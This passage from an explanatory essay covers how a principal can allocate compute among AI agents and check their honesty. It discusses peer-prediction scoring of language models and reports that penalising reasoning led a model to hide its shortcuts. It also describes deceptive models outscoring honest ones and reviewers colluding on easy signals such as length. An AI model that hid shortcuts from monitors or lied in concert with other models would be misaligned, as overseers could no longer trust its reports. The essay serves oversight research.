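Reserving sales for weaker bidders does less harm where those bidders are already competitive. Small and large firms bid similar amounts in the smallest timber sales, and Athey and colleagues found that choosing carefully which sales to reserve would have cost almost nothing. A principal could similarly reserve small compute grants for weaker agents and leave large ones open to all agents.

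The principal could also divide the compute into separate pools for strong and weaker agents. Suppose there are two blocks of compute, each enough for one project. The strong agents have projects worth 80 and 70 points, and the weaker agents have projects worth 40 and 30. Giving each group one block produces at most 120 points, compared with 150 if the best two projects win. But proposals are easier to compare when the agents behind them are equally persuasive. If separate pools let the principal find the best project in each group, they produce 120 points, compared with an average of 110 from choosing two of the four projects at random.

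### Peer prediction

When the principal can't check a claim, it can compare what several agents say about it. Peer prediction rewards an agent if its answer helps predict the others' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts this method to language models. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the scoring model can be much weaker than the models it scores.

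Several models, called participants, answer the same question. For each pair, one participant is the source and the other is the target. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, reads the source's answer, and then estimates again. The source's score is

log(probability after reading the source) − log(probability before)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 12.5%, the source scores −0.69. The participants then change roles until each has been paired with the others as both source and target. The expert earns its own score under a proper scoring rule.

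An honest answer reveals what the source knows about the question, which usually helps the expert predict what another informed participant will say. A false or vague answer helps less. Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, each model does best by being honest when the others are, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. But the theorem doesn't rule out that models could gain by lying as a group.

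They also prove that honesty is approximately best when models have different starting beliefs, provided that there are enough participants and experts from the same population. The number of each that guarantees this is

16 × (V / e) × log(V / e + number of possible answers / d)

where V limits how much beliefs can vary, e is the largest gain from lying that the principal will tolerate, and d is the chance that the guarantee fails. If V is 2, e is 0.1 and d is 0.05, a question with four possible answers needs about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the figure is around 1.6 million. Small groups must therefore rely on experimental evidence.

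Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores differed between the two groups. Models that judged the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert.

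Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it using peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining it with a judge of 7 billion parameters instead was less effective.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert does well because it can't answer the question itself and has to rely on the source, so honest sources help it a great deal and deceptive ones do more damage. But the pattern doesn't hold for every pair of models. When the participants were copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 78.5% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on 44.3%, which is worse than chance.

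### From questions to proposals

These questions had correct answers that several models could work out independently, but perhaps only the agent making a proposal knows its value. If agent B knows nothing about agent A's project, B's opinion of it won't help predict anyone else's. The principal would first have to give other agents the proposal and enough compute to study it.

How well peer prediction tracks accuracy also depends on the subject. The correlation between the models' average peer-prediction scores and their accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical fields, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction is probably better suited to claims about whether a derivation is correct or a method has failed before than to claims that a research direction is promising.

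Reviewers must have no stake in the decision beyond their score. If agent B would gain 20 points by winning a block of compute over agent A, it has a reason to criticise A's proposal unless doing so would reduce its peer-prediction reward by more than 20 points. The principal could avoid this by using reviewers that aren't competing for the block.

Reviewers may also find something easier to agree on than a project's value. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and two reviewers who read carefully each judge them correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time and score an average of 0.07. If half the proposals are long and both reviewers call the long ones good, they always agree and score 0.69. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes each participant's information as given and doesn't cover how participants choose what to look at.

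The reviewers could settle on length without exchanging messages. Qiu and colleagues also found that, in one test with four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. In another test, a much weaker expert handled widespread deception better, but the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

A principal can limit these problems by choosing reviewers from different developers and auditing a random sample of the proposals. If reviews with higher peer-prediction scores aren't more accurate in that sample, the principal should stop using the scores. The method takes a modest amount of compute. Scoring all 37,000 answers from two models took 20 to 80 GPU-hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge to evaluate one model.

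### Penalties for what agents write

Reading an agent's written reasoning can help a weaker auditor find out what the agent did, but penalising what it writes can make this harder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model used 61% fewer terms related to shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

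An auditor that relied only on the model's reasoning could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. If the penalty for a shortcut equals the gain from it, the audit rate needed to deter shortcuts rises from 56% to 79%.

Penalising only the proposal may not avoid this. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model during training for revealing in its output that it had cheated also removed mentions of the cheating from its reasoning.

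If a principal penalises agents for admitting that a result is weak or a test failed, they may admit less without becoming more honest. The principal should base penalties on independent evidence, such as test results and usage records, and punish a concealed problem more heavily than a disclosed one. Some incentive to hide problems will remain, because a disclosed weakness can be a good reason to fund another project instead.
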